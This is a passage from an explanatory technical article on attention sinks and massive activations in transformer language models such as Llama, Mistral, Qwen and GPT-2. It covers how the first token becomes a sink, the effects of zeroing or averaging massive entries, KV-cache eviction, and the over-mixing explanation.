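*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* locates the jump at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. The layer number may depend on how one defines the jump. The paper gives layer 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, but Gu and colleagues found that the first token's norm in the closely related LLaMA3-8B was far above the other tokens' norms from layer 2.

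Normalisation also contributes to the jump. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's state is concentrated more than other tokens' states in the entries that RMSNorm multiplies by large learned constants, so its normalised copy is longer than theirs before the feed-forward block amplifies it further. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* tests each step by removing it. Without the normalisation before the feed-forward block, the massive activations persisted but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Other layers must therefore be able to start the growth, even if a single layer normally produces most of it.

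The details also differ between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes massive activations to particular feed-forward blocks, but reports that an explanation published earlier in 2026 relies on a condition that only a few models meet.

### From massive activations to attention

The first token of LLaMA3-8B becomes a sink because of the direction of its key. A huge state does not automatically attract attention, because the head reads a normalised copy. Gu and colleagues found that this token has much shorter keys and values than other tokens.

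An attention score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine similarity between them, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. For example, if a head has 128 entries per vector and a query of length 10, an ordinary key of length 20 with a similarity of 0.05 gets a score of 0.9. A first-token key of length 8 with a similarity of 0.8 gets 5.7. Even with 100 such ordinary tokens, the first token receives 54% of the attention. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Gu and colleagues measured, in which the first token had a comparatively small product of lengths and a large cosine similarity.

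The massive activations keep the direction of the first token's key nearly constant. After normalisation, all but a few entries in the token's state are close to zero, so its key is a weighted sum of a few rows of the key matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys usually vary along only one or two dimensions. Training can therefore adjust a head's queries so that most of them point towards this key. No sink forms in heads where ordinary queries lie closer to the other tokens' keys. GPT-2's query bias also turns queries towards the first token's key, by adding the same vector to each query. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a model without this bias could get the same effect if its states share a constant feature that the query matrix converts into a fixed vector.

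Sinks also depend on the size of a head's query and key vectors. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced these vectors from 128 entries to 8, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 4%. They think this happened because the sink's key is hard to separate from the other keys in so few dimensions.

In finished Llama models, the sink depends heavily on the massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that clamping three massive entries in Llama-3-8B reduced attention to the BOS token from 0.675 to 0.049. But a model can learn to build a sink without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and compared the two phenomena:

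| Version | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that limits each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights in training) | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Trained only on predictions at least 1,024 tokens into a text | 13.0% | 38,470 |

When one entry of a state is large, the function that limits each entry cannot shrink the others, so massive activations would be of little use in this model. The model still made its first token a sink by some other means. In the version trained only on long contexts, the activations grew tenfold while most of the sinks disappeared. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that also separated the two. Changing how training signals pass through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but left sinks in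 place. Massive activations are therefore one way to build a sink, and large ones do not guarantee it.

### Whether the token or the place makes the sink

GPT-2 responds to the place. In models with rotary positions, the swap experiment by Kiya and colleagues separates the place from the BOS token. The full results, from 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens, give the share of heads in which a position received more than 0.3 of the attention on average:

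| Model | First position, normal order | First position, after the swap | BOS at the sixteenth position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Before the swap, practically no heads had a sink at the sixteenth position. Both the token and its position can therefore produce a sink, but their relative importance differs between models. The Llama models turn almost any first token into a sink, while Mistral depends mainly on the BOS token. When the text contained no BOS token, only 3% of Mistral's heads had a sink at the first position.

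The first position could matter because of its number or because the token there can attend only to itself. Kiya and colleagues tested both possibilities in five models, without BOS tokens. They first rotated the first token's key as if it stood at a random later position. The share of heads with a sink changed by less than three percentage points in four models and rose from 3% to 15% in Mistral. They then forced the token at the sixteenth position to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads with a sink there rose from 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B and from 0% to 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral.

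Applying this restriction in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the full effect in all five models. Applying it in middle or late layers had almost no effect. This fits the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, in which the early attention blocks prepare the state that a feed-forward block then amplifies. Models seem to identify a token as first by its unmixed value in the early layers.

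The token's meaning matters little. With random tokens as input, Gu and colleagues still found a sink at the first position in 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads, compared with 99% for ordinary text. But the training data can move the sink. When they trained a small model on texts whose first two tokens had been replaced with random ones, the sink shifted mostly to the second token. A fixed token placed second or third during training also became the sink. In a similar experiment in *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a fixed token became the sink when it was second but not when it was sixteenth. This may be because the first fifteen tokens cannot attend to the sixteenth, which makes it less useful as a place for surplus attention.

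### Repeated words that pass for a first token

When a user asks them to repeat a single word many times, some language models start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues attribute the drift to an error by the circuit that detects the first token.

Suppose a prompt contains five tokens followed by repeated copies of the word "poem". If a head spreads its attention evenly, the copies receive 67% of it after ten repetitions and 99% after 500. In the first layer, all the copies have the same value vector, because rotary encoding changes only queries and keys. The head's output therefore approaches that vector, which is also what it would output if "poem" stood alone at the first position. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the repetitions continue, the state of the last copy converges to the state of a single "poem" with nothing before it.

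The later layers then process the copies as they would a first token. In LLaMA-2, the copies activate the same sink neurons, their norms rise to about that of the BOS token, and they attract abnormally high attention. Setting the sink neurons to zero reduced the norms of both the BOS token and the copies, which is good evidence that one mechanism raises both. Yona and colleagues also used their analysis to construct sequences of similar but not identical tokens that create false sinks.

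Gu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B inputs made of one repeated token, and none of the heads they measured had a sink at the first position. If every token has the same massive activations, attention spreads over all of them and no single position gets a large share. Kiya and colleagues confirmed this in Llama-3.2-3B, where a sequence of identical tokens had massive activations at every position. When they inserted one different token near the start, the massive activations appeared before it and subsided after it, and the sink returned to the beginning.

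GPT-2 is a useful comparison because its position vectors make identical words differ from the start. In GPT2-XL, 62% of heads kept their sink at the first position when the input was one repeated token, compared with 77% for ordinary text. Fu and colleagues also found that GPT-2 kept its sink on such input, while Llama 2 lost it.

### Which edits would destroy the sink

For GPT-2, the circuit predicts that changing the word at the first position will have no effect on the sink, while replacing its position vector, or the signal the first feed-forward block makes from it, will remove the sink almost entirely. The interventions confirm both. Setting only the three huge entries to zero should weaken the sink less, since almost two thirds of the attention survived when the key matrices ignored them. (Zeroing them in the stream could change the key further, because normalisation would then enlarge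 whatever remains.)

In a Llama model, the effect of an edit should depend on whether it comes before or after the massive activations form. To prevent them, an earlier edit has to turn the state away from *s*, and a small turn is unlikely to be enough. Because the formula squares the similarity to *s*, an edit to LLaMA2-7B that halved the similarity would leave the massive entries a quarter as large. By the norms given earlier, that is still about 30 times the norm of an ordinary stream, so they would still dominate the normalised copy. The similarity would have to fall to about one eleventh of its usual value to bring them down to ordinary size.

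If an unmixed value creates the sink, as Kiya and colleagues propose, then replacing the first token's attention output in the first few layers with a mixture of other tokens' values should prevent it. Their experiments show that isolating a later token creates a sink, but they did not test the reverse, which is mixing other tokens' values into position 0. The vocabulary test indicates that swapping one ordinary word for another should make little difference in a Llama model. In Mistral, however, moving the BOS token away from the first position removes most of the sink there.

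After the massive activations have formed, the sink depends on the direction of the first token's key. Normalisation protects that direction, so the sink should survive a steering vector of moderate size, but not the removal of the massive entries. In the invented head above, reducing the first key's similarity to the query from 0.8 to 0.05 would cut its share of attention from 54% to less than 1%. An edit that works only through the value route would leave the sink in that layer intact.

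## Setting a few numbers at the first position to zero

Removing the first token's massive entries made LLaMA2-13B collapse, and the details of the experiment show what later layers need from that token.

### The experiment in LLaMA2

LLaMA2-13B has 40 layers and keeps 5,120 numbers for each token. Sun and colleagues found that its massive activations always occur in entries 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Across 100 texts of 4,096 tokens, the two values averaged −1,277.5 and −787.8, with standard deviations of 14.6 and 8.0, about 1% of the size of each average. An entry of median size averaged −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, twice the size of its average.

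Sun and colleagues ran the model normally through layer 4, where the two entries first become massive. They then set both entries to zero and ran the remaining 36 layers on the altered state. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this edit changes two of the 5.12 million numbers in layer 4's output. In a second version, they set the two entries to their average values instead.

They then measured perplexity on three text collections: WikiText (Wikipedia articles), C4 (web pages) and PG-19 (old books). They also averaged the model's accuracy on five question-answering tests, without giving it any worked examples.

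| Model and edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| 13B, set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |
| 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| 7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| 7B, set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |

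Random guessing would score about 40%, because three of the tests offer two answers per question and the other two usually offer four. With the entries set to zero, neither model scored higher than that.

In the 7B model, massive activations occupy entries 1415 and 2533 at both the first token and the first full stop or line break, so most texts have four. Sun and colleagues set all four to zero in the output of layer 2, so some of the damage may come from the edit at the full stop or line break. The infinite perplexity probably reflects the limits of computer arithmetic, since Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the edit and measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText.

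Sun and colleagues also left out the BOS token, so the edited token in the 13B model was whatever word began the text. When they added BOS at the start, the massive activations in both models stayed in the same entries and positions.

### Why the results point to a constant

Sun and colleagues also zeroed the same number of median-sized entries, which did no harm. This control shows that not every change at that layer wrecks the model, but it is weak in another respect, because a median-sized entry is already close to zero and deleting it hardly changes the state. A fairer test would delete entries elsewhere that are as large as the massive activations, but the 13B model has none. After its two massive activations, the next largest value in the layer is 51.

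Replacing the two entries with their averages is more informative. If later tokens got information about the text from these entries, giving every text the same two values would destroy that information and make predictions worse. But perplexity in the 13B model stayed the same to two decimal places.

The causal mask already keeps information about later words out of the first position. Replacing the massive entries there with their averages shows that the model does not use them to store which word came first. The replacement is more informative in the 7B model, where the first full stop also has massive entries and can attend to the whole opening sentence. Those entries could have held a summary of that sentence, but replacing them with averages made almost no difference.

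The later layers depend on large values in those entries. A constant alone is not enough, because zero is also the same for every text. Sun and colleagues therefore describe these large values as biases, like *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*. When they trained a GPT-2 with explicit constants in its attention blocks, it developed no massive activations.

In CLIP ViT-L, an image model, zeroing the two largest activations also lowered classification accuracy considerably, while setting them to their averages again made almost no difference. These activations appear at image patches in varying places, so a model can store such a constant somewhere other than the first position.

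### Changing one entry by degrees

Smaller changes to a massive entry show how it affects attention. In the smallest GPT-2, the largest entry at the first position is number 447, with a value of about 3,000. On a short prompt, scaling it up slightly raised attention to the first token in 99.9% of all heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. Scaling it down lowered that attention. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 showed the same trend.

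This test changed the entry after normalisation, so the other entries stayed as they were. If the normalised entry rises by *δ*, the first token's key gains *δw*, where *w* is the row of the key matrix that multiplies entry 447. The attention score from a token with query *q* then rises by

*δ*(*q*·*w*) / √64

because each head's vectors have 64 entries. The sign of the change depends only on *q*·*w*. From layer 4 upwards, this product is positive for almost every query, whatever the token, which is why nearly all the weights moved in the same direction.

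### How two zeros spread through the model

Setting a massive entry to zero before normalisation has a much larger effect. Suppose the other 5,118 entries of the first token in LLaMA2-13B have a root mean square of 0.6. The whole stream then has a norm of about 1,500, nearly all of it from the two massive entries. Without them, the norm is about 43.

RMSNorm scales the original and edited vectors to the same length. Before the edit, the normalised vector has two entries of about −61 and −38, and the others are around 0.03. After the edit, those two are zero and the others are around 1. The two normalised vectors are almost at right angles, so every head computes a key and value unrelated to the original ones. By the same arithmetic, halving both massive entries should be nearly harmless, because they would still be much larger than the others and keep their ratio.

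Setting these entries to zero once has a lasting effect because later layers do not restore the massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the amounts that blocks in the middle of a model add to these entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. The first token therefore lacks its usual key in nearly every layer after the edit.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues tested the effect on attention in LLaMA3 8B in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). They removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the BOS token and left the rest of that layer unchanged. The norm of the BOS stream then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, instead of exceeding them about a hundredfold. Normally, 85% to 100% of heads give BOS at least 0.3 of their attention on average, but after the edit no head in any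 layer did. This is strong evidence for the key route, although the edit removed the block's entire output for BOS, not just the largest entries.

In the experiment on Llama-3-8B described earlier, clamping three massive entries cut attention to BOS from 0.675 to 0.049 and raised the share left for all other tokens from 0.325 to 0.951. By the two-route formula, the text's contribution to an average head's output at later tokens therefore grew to roughly 2.9 times its usual size, while the constant contribution from the first token almost disappeared. The first token's value vector also changed, but this had little effect because its weight was only 0.049.

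Each later token therefore receives too much from the other tokens, in many heads at once. The same error then occurs in the next layer, which starts from these distorted states. In LLaMA2-13B this can happen in more than 30 successive layers, none of which was trained on such states. This explanation is consistent with the size of the collapse, but it is an inference from separate measurements in different Llama models.

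### Models that do not collapse

Sun and colleagues tested the edit in only two language models. Owen and colleagues repeated it in 17 models from several families, once with the BOS token and once without. Like Sun and colleagues, they edited the massive activations at all positions, in the layer where they first appear. With the BOS token, the perplexities on WikiText were:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
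|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
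| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

Six models collapsed, three became much worse, and eight were hardly affected. Setting the entries to their averages instead made almost no difference in any of these 17 models. An eighteenth model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove.

The edited Mistral model has a perplexity of 26 million. A model that gave every token in Mistral's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, about 33,000, so the edited model must be giving high probability to the wrong tokens.

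Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in both GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, so zeroing them changes only the first position in each model. This ruins one model and barely affects the other. Whether zeroing the massive activations destroys a model therefore depends on the model, even when the edit is the same.

Model size does not predict the damage, since Gemma-3-4B is badly damaged while the smaller and larger Gemma-3 models are not. The type of feed-forward block predicts it only roughly. Models without gated blocks are mostly undamaged, but so are Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, which have them. Owen and colleagues report no clear indicator, but they describe a weak pattern in which the damage tends to be worse where massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant through the middle layers and vanish suddenly at the end. In Falcon-2-11B, which loses little, the massive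 activations grow in several steps.

One reason may be that later layers rebuild the massive activations after a single edit. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that these activations grow in several stages in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. Blocking one stage only partly undid their effect on the model's states, while blocking all the stages undid it completely. If perplexity doesn't change after one edit to such a model, the model may still need these entries.

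This cannot be the whole explanation, because entry 447 in the smallest GPT-2 also gets most of its size from a single feed-forward block, yet the model still works after the edit. Its attention sink doesn't depend entirely on the huge entries, since most of the sink's attention remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues stopped the key matrices from using them. GPT-2 may keep enough of its sink to work normally, but the perplexity of 30.57 was reported without a measurement of attention.

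Other properties of the first token can matter more than its massive entries. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing these entries raises perplexity from 6.38 to 7.09, while leaving out the BOS token raises it to 122.6.

### Newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. More recent tests still show that models depend on the first token's largest entries, though the edits differ from the original one.

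*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* masks part of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, starting at the layer where the massive activations emerge. The method chooses entries by the size of the learned constants that normalisation multiplies them by. With 10% to 70% of the entries masked, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed between 54.0% and 54.3%, slightly above the original 53.8%. With all of them masked, it fell to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Masking entries chosen at random or by largest activation caused a substantial loss.

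The model can also learn to work without any of these numbers. After fine-tuning with the full mask, it scored 52.4% on MMLU. The dependence therefore comes from how the other weights use the first token, which training can change.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for every token. In these hybrids, the first token's largest entries peak just before each ordinary attention layer. The researchers set the four largest to zero at each of these points in six models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

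Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, while perplexity on WikiText rose only from 11.6 to 20.1. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest of three tests that require finding a piece of information hidden in a long text. It makes sense that retrieval suffered most, since only the ordinary attention layers can look up individual earlier tokens.

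Zeroing four random entries did no harm in the two hybrids where Su and colleagues tried it. They also looked for four other entries whose deletion would remove about as much of the stream's length as zeroing the original four did, and found none in 4,096 cases per model. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether the original four matter because of which entries they are or because they are so large.

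A further control replaced each of the four entries with its average over all tokens in the same prompt. Including ordinary tokens in the average made the entries much smaller, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged only the massive values and so kept them massive. Accuracy on four retrieval tests fell from 28.9% to 21.9% in the smaller model and from 47.1% to 21.9% in the larger one. Losing the large values is therefore enough to lower accuracy, even when the entries are not set to zero.

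### What the zeroing experiments leave open

Setting the massive entries to zero also enlarges all the others. To separate these two effects, Su and colleagues divided the edited state by the same number as before the edit, which kept the remaining entries at their usual small size. The table shows average accuracy on the four retrieval tests.

| Hybrid model | Unchanged | Zeroed, normalised as usual | Zeroed, others kept at their usual size |
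|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters | 28.9% | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 47.1% | 28.9% | 22.3% |

The enlargement accounts for about 44% of the loss in the smaller model, but preventing it in the larger model made things worse. So whether the enlarged entries do harm depends on the model, even when the designs are similar.

The separate contributions of the key and value routes are also unknown, because zeroing changes both vectors at once. An experiment could separate them by measuring perplexity twice, once with later tokens given the edited key and the original value, and once with the original key and the edited value. The loss of the sink in LLaMA3 8B makes the key route the more likely cause of the collapse in that model, but doesn't show how much of the collapse it causes.

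The damage can also depend on what a model has been fine-tuned to do. The Qwen3-4B whose MMLU score fell to near chance had been tuned to follow instructions. A version tuned on mathematics scored 20.3% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without the mask and 20.9% with the same full mask. On Math500, a harder set, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.3%. The two-route formula describes how an edit reaches the later tokens, but it does not predict which abilities the model will keep.

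## Removing the first token, and whether the sink slows the spread of changes

Removing the first token leaves later tokens nothing to attend to at that position, whereas zeroing its massive entries leaves a damaged token there. The effects of removal depend on when it happens.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

The KV cache grows with every token, so a chatbot that runs all day eventually runs out of memory. Window attention prevents this by keeping only the most recent keys and values, for example the last 1,024, and discarding older ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that models break down as soon as the first tokens leave the cache. With window attention, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the researchers kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity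 was 5.40. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the tokens' content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. That holds better for Llama 2 than for Mistral, where Kiya and colleagues found that the sink mostly follows the BOS token.

The damage varied a great deal between models. This table gives perplexity on 400,000 tokens of old books, by the number of initial tokens kept in the cache:

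| Model | None | One | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The two-route formula explains the collapse. Without the first token, its weight *a* becomes zero, and a head's output changes from *a*·*v*₀ + (1 − *a*)·*u* to just *u*. If *a* was 0.8, the other tokens' contribution becomes five times as large, and if *a* was 0.99, it becomes 100 times as large. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation in terms of the softmax, whose denominator loses its largest term.

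The next token in the cache can't replace the first as the sink, because its stored key and value were computed when it was an ordinary token. Xiao and colleagues also tested a slower method that discards the stored keys and values at each step and recomputes them from the latest tokens, as if those tokens were a new text. Perplexity then stays low. The oldest token in the window is then at position 0 and can attend only to itself, so it presumably becomes a new sink.

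For the same reason, deleting the first token from the input does much less harm than evicting it from the cache. When Peng and colleagues left BOS out of the input to Llama-3.1-8B, the sink was weaker in the first two layers and back to normal from the third. The loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) rose only from 2.66 to 2.79 on texts of up to 64 tokens. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the sink almost disappeared, yet the loss dropped slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. Mistral evidently works without a BOS token, even though its perplexity rose to 26 million when Owen and colleagues kept BOS but damaged it by zeroing the model's massive activations.

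Llama 2 needs several initial tokens in the cache, and Xiao and colleagues suspect the cause is how its training data was prepared. The developers added BOS to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a more or less random token. To test this explanation, Xiao and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters. A standard model had a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token kept and 18.05 with two. A model trained with the same learnable token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that token alone. But with no initial tokens in the cache, the standard model's perplexity was 27.87 and the other model's was 1,235. Training with a consistent first token concentrates the model's dependence on one position, so losing that position does more harm.

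### The over-mixing explanation

These results show that many models depend on the sink, but not why training produces it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which the states of different tokens become so alike that the model can no longer distinguish them.

Barbero and colleagues start from the fact that a head outputs a weighted average of values, and averages tend to be more alike than the things that go into them. If a model had only attention, with no residual connections or feed-forward blocks, its token states would approach one another exponentially fast as layers were added. Long texts make this worse because attention scores have a limited range, so as the number of tokens grows, the softmax spreads its weight more evenly and each head averages over more of the text. Real models have residual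 connections, which carry each token's old state forward, but Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long contexts need another way to keep token states from becoming too similar.

When a head gives nearly all its attention to a sink at the first token, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream because the sink's value vector is short. The state of the token being processed stays nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. Of the value vectors they compared in this head, the one for BOS is the shortest and the one for the apostrophe is the longest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a very small one the rest of the time.

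They also derive a bound on how strongly one token's starting vector can affect another token's final state. Lee's bound, described earlier, counts the routes between two tokens. This one weights each route by the attention along it:

sensitivity ≤ *C*^*L* × (sum over all routes of *w*₁·*w*₂·…·*w*_*L*)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *C* depends on the model's matrices, and each *w* is the attention on one step of the route, summed over all heads. Steps that stay at the same token get an extra 1/*H*, where *H* is the number of heads, to account for the residual connection. When more attention goes to the sink, the routes between other tokens have smaller weights, which lowers the bound. The proof treats attention weights as fixed, so it covers the value route but not the key route.

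The simplified model of "The river froze" gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose someone adds a vector *d* to the stream of "The". With BOS present, "froze" changes by 0.10*d* after two layers and 0.25*d* after three. Without BOS, the remaining weights in each row have to add up to 1, so "froze" now gives 0.08 to "The", 0.67 to "river" and 0.25 to itself. The change is then 0.52*d* after two layers and 1.89*d* after three. (The streams themselves also grow faster without a sink, so normalisation would narrow this gap in a real model.)

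### Changing one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "the greatest writer in the English language" to "the best writer", which replaces one token with another. They compared the token states of the two versions at each layer, with and without BOS at the start. The changed word disturbed the states much more without BOS. Each token's attention was also spread over more of the text.

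In a second test, they asked Gemma 7B to add up longer and longer lists of numbers and measured how far the final token states were from their average. The states were more spread out with BOS than without it, and the difference grew with the length of the list.

Both results fit the over-mixing account, but the first comes from one paragraph in one model. Removing BOS may also do more than remove the sink. Gemma-2-9B, a later model in the same family, predicts text much worse without BOS, as noted earlier. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS in a similar way, some of the extra disturbance may occur because the model no longer works properly.

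Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on mixing in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. They left the tokens in place and calculated how making a head's attention uniform would change the similarity between token states. The states would become considerably more alike in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B.

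Súkeník and colleagues also prove that this need not happen, because the matrices that turn values into updates can push states apart by more than the averaging pulls them together. For a simplified attention step, they derive one condition under which denser attention always makes tokens more alike and another under which it always makes them less alike. About half of the heads they measured meet the first condition and few meet the second, so denser attention usually makes tokens more alike.

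A head can also avoid mixing tokens without a sink, by having each token attend to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B give at least 40% of their attention to the token itself, as do 6% in GPT-2 Medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. They suggest that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights. In the simplest case, where the states of *n* tokens are all at right angles to one another, the usual training penalty on the combined query and key matrices is proportional to √*n* for a sink and to *n* when each token attends to itself. For 1,024 tokens, the penalty is 32 times smaller with a sink.

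### Model size, context length and training with BOS

If sinks exist to limit mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues tested the first prediction in the Llama 3.1 family by counting the heads whose average attention to BOS exceeded 0.8 across 170 texts.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
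| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The trend is in the predicted direction, but depth, width and the number of heads all increase together in this family, so the comparison cannot show that depth is responsible.

To test the effect of context length, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and the share of heads with a sink rose with length. All the models reached similar losses. This supports the prediction. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions far into a text, it had fewer sinks than their standard model. They argue that sinks help heads focus on nearby tokens, which would matter less in such training. So the length of the text may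 affect sinks differently from the distance over which the model has to use information.

Barbero and colleagues also varied how BOS appeared in training. They trained the models in this table on 30 billion tokens, either letting tokens attend to earlier documents in the same chunk or restricting them to their own document. The table shows how many heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention.

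| Training | Input when tested | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across documents, no fixed BOS | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| Across documents, BOS always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Across documents, BOS always first | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Within documents, no BOS | Text alone | 28% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS always first | BOS and text | 91% | 2.67 |
| Within documents, BOS always first | Text alone | 0% | 7.78 |

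A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 for a loss of 2.69. A model trained with BOS always in first position therefore predicts far worse without it, whereas a model trained without BOS uses whatever token comes first.

Barbero and colleagues infer that models need sinks because sinks appear in every training set-up. But the model with sinks in 28% of its heads predicts text as well as those with sinks in 91%. At this size, at least, a model can do with far fewer sinks than training sometimes produces. The severe losses occur when someone removes a token the model has learned to rely on.

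### Why the sink damps some changes and broadcasts others

The sink protects a model from small changes to other tokens, but an edit to the sink itself can wreck the model's output. Both effects follow from attention weights adding up to 1. When a token puts 0.8 of its attention on the first position, a change to the first token's value has a weight of 0.8, and changes to all the other tokens share the remaining 0.2.

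In the simplified model, adding *d* to "The" changes "froze" by 0.10*d* after two layers. Adding the same vector to BOS changes "froze" by 2.15*d*, about 20 times as much. Barbero and colleagues' bound is also larger for BOS than for "The", because the routes that start at the sink have the largest weights.

Changes to the key add to the difference. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the attention weight on the sink as an implicit gate that controls how active each head is. In the formula, the gate is the factor 1 − *a* in front of *u*. Changing the sink's key opens or closes this gate for the whole text, whereas changing an ordinary token's key mostly affects how much attention that token gets. An edit that weakens the sink also removes some of the damping, so changes at other tokens can spread further.

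This comparison assumes changes of equal size in the values. The massive activations shield the first token from a vector added to the residual stream, as the earlier calculation showed. They don't protect keys and values already in the cache, because the model computes those after normalisation. *KVQuant* (2024), which saves memory by storing keys and values with fewer bits, showed that rounding errors in the first token harmed predictions disproportionately. Storing only that token at 16-bit precision improved perplexity, particularly when the other tokens had two bits per number.

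The damping also varies with depth. Xiao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B the bottom two layers attend mostly to recent tokens, while the layers above attend heavily to the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose a similar pattern for language models in general, with broad mixing in the early layers, limited mixing in the middle and selective refinement at the end. The effect of a changed word should therefore spread fairly freely to its neighbours at first, and more slowly once the sink has formed.

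### Separate roles for sinks and massive activations

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens.

In the two-route formula, the sink makes 1 − *a* small, which reduces the contribution *u* from ordinary tokens. The other term, *a*·*v*₀, could still be large because *a* is large. Massive activations can limit its effect because they make the first token's value nearly constant, and in the models measured so far that value is also short. Later tokens can therefore attend heavily to the first token without taking in much that is specific to it.

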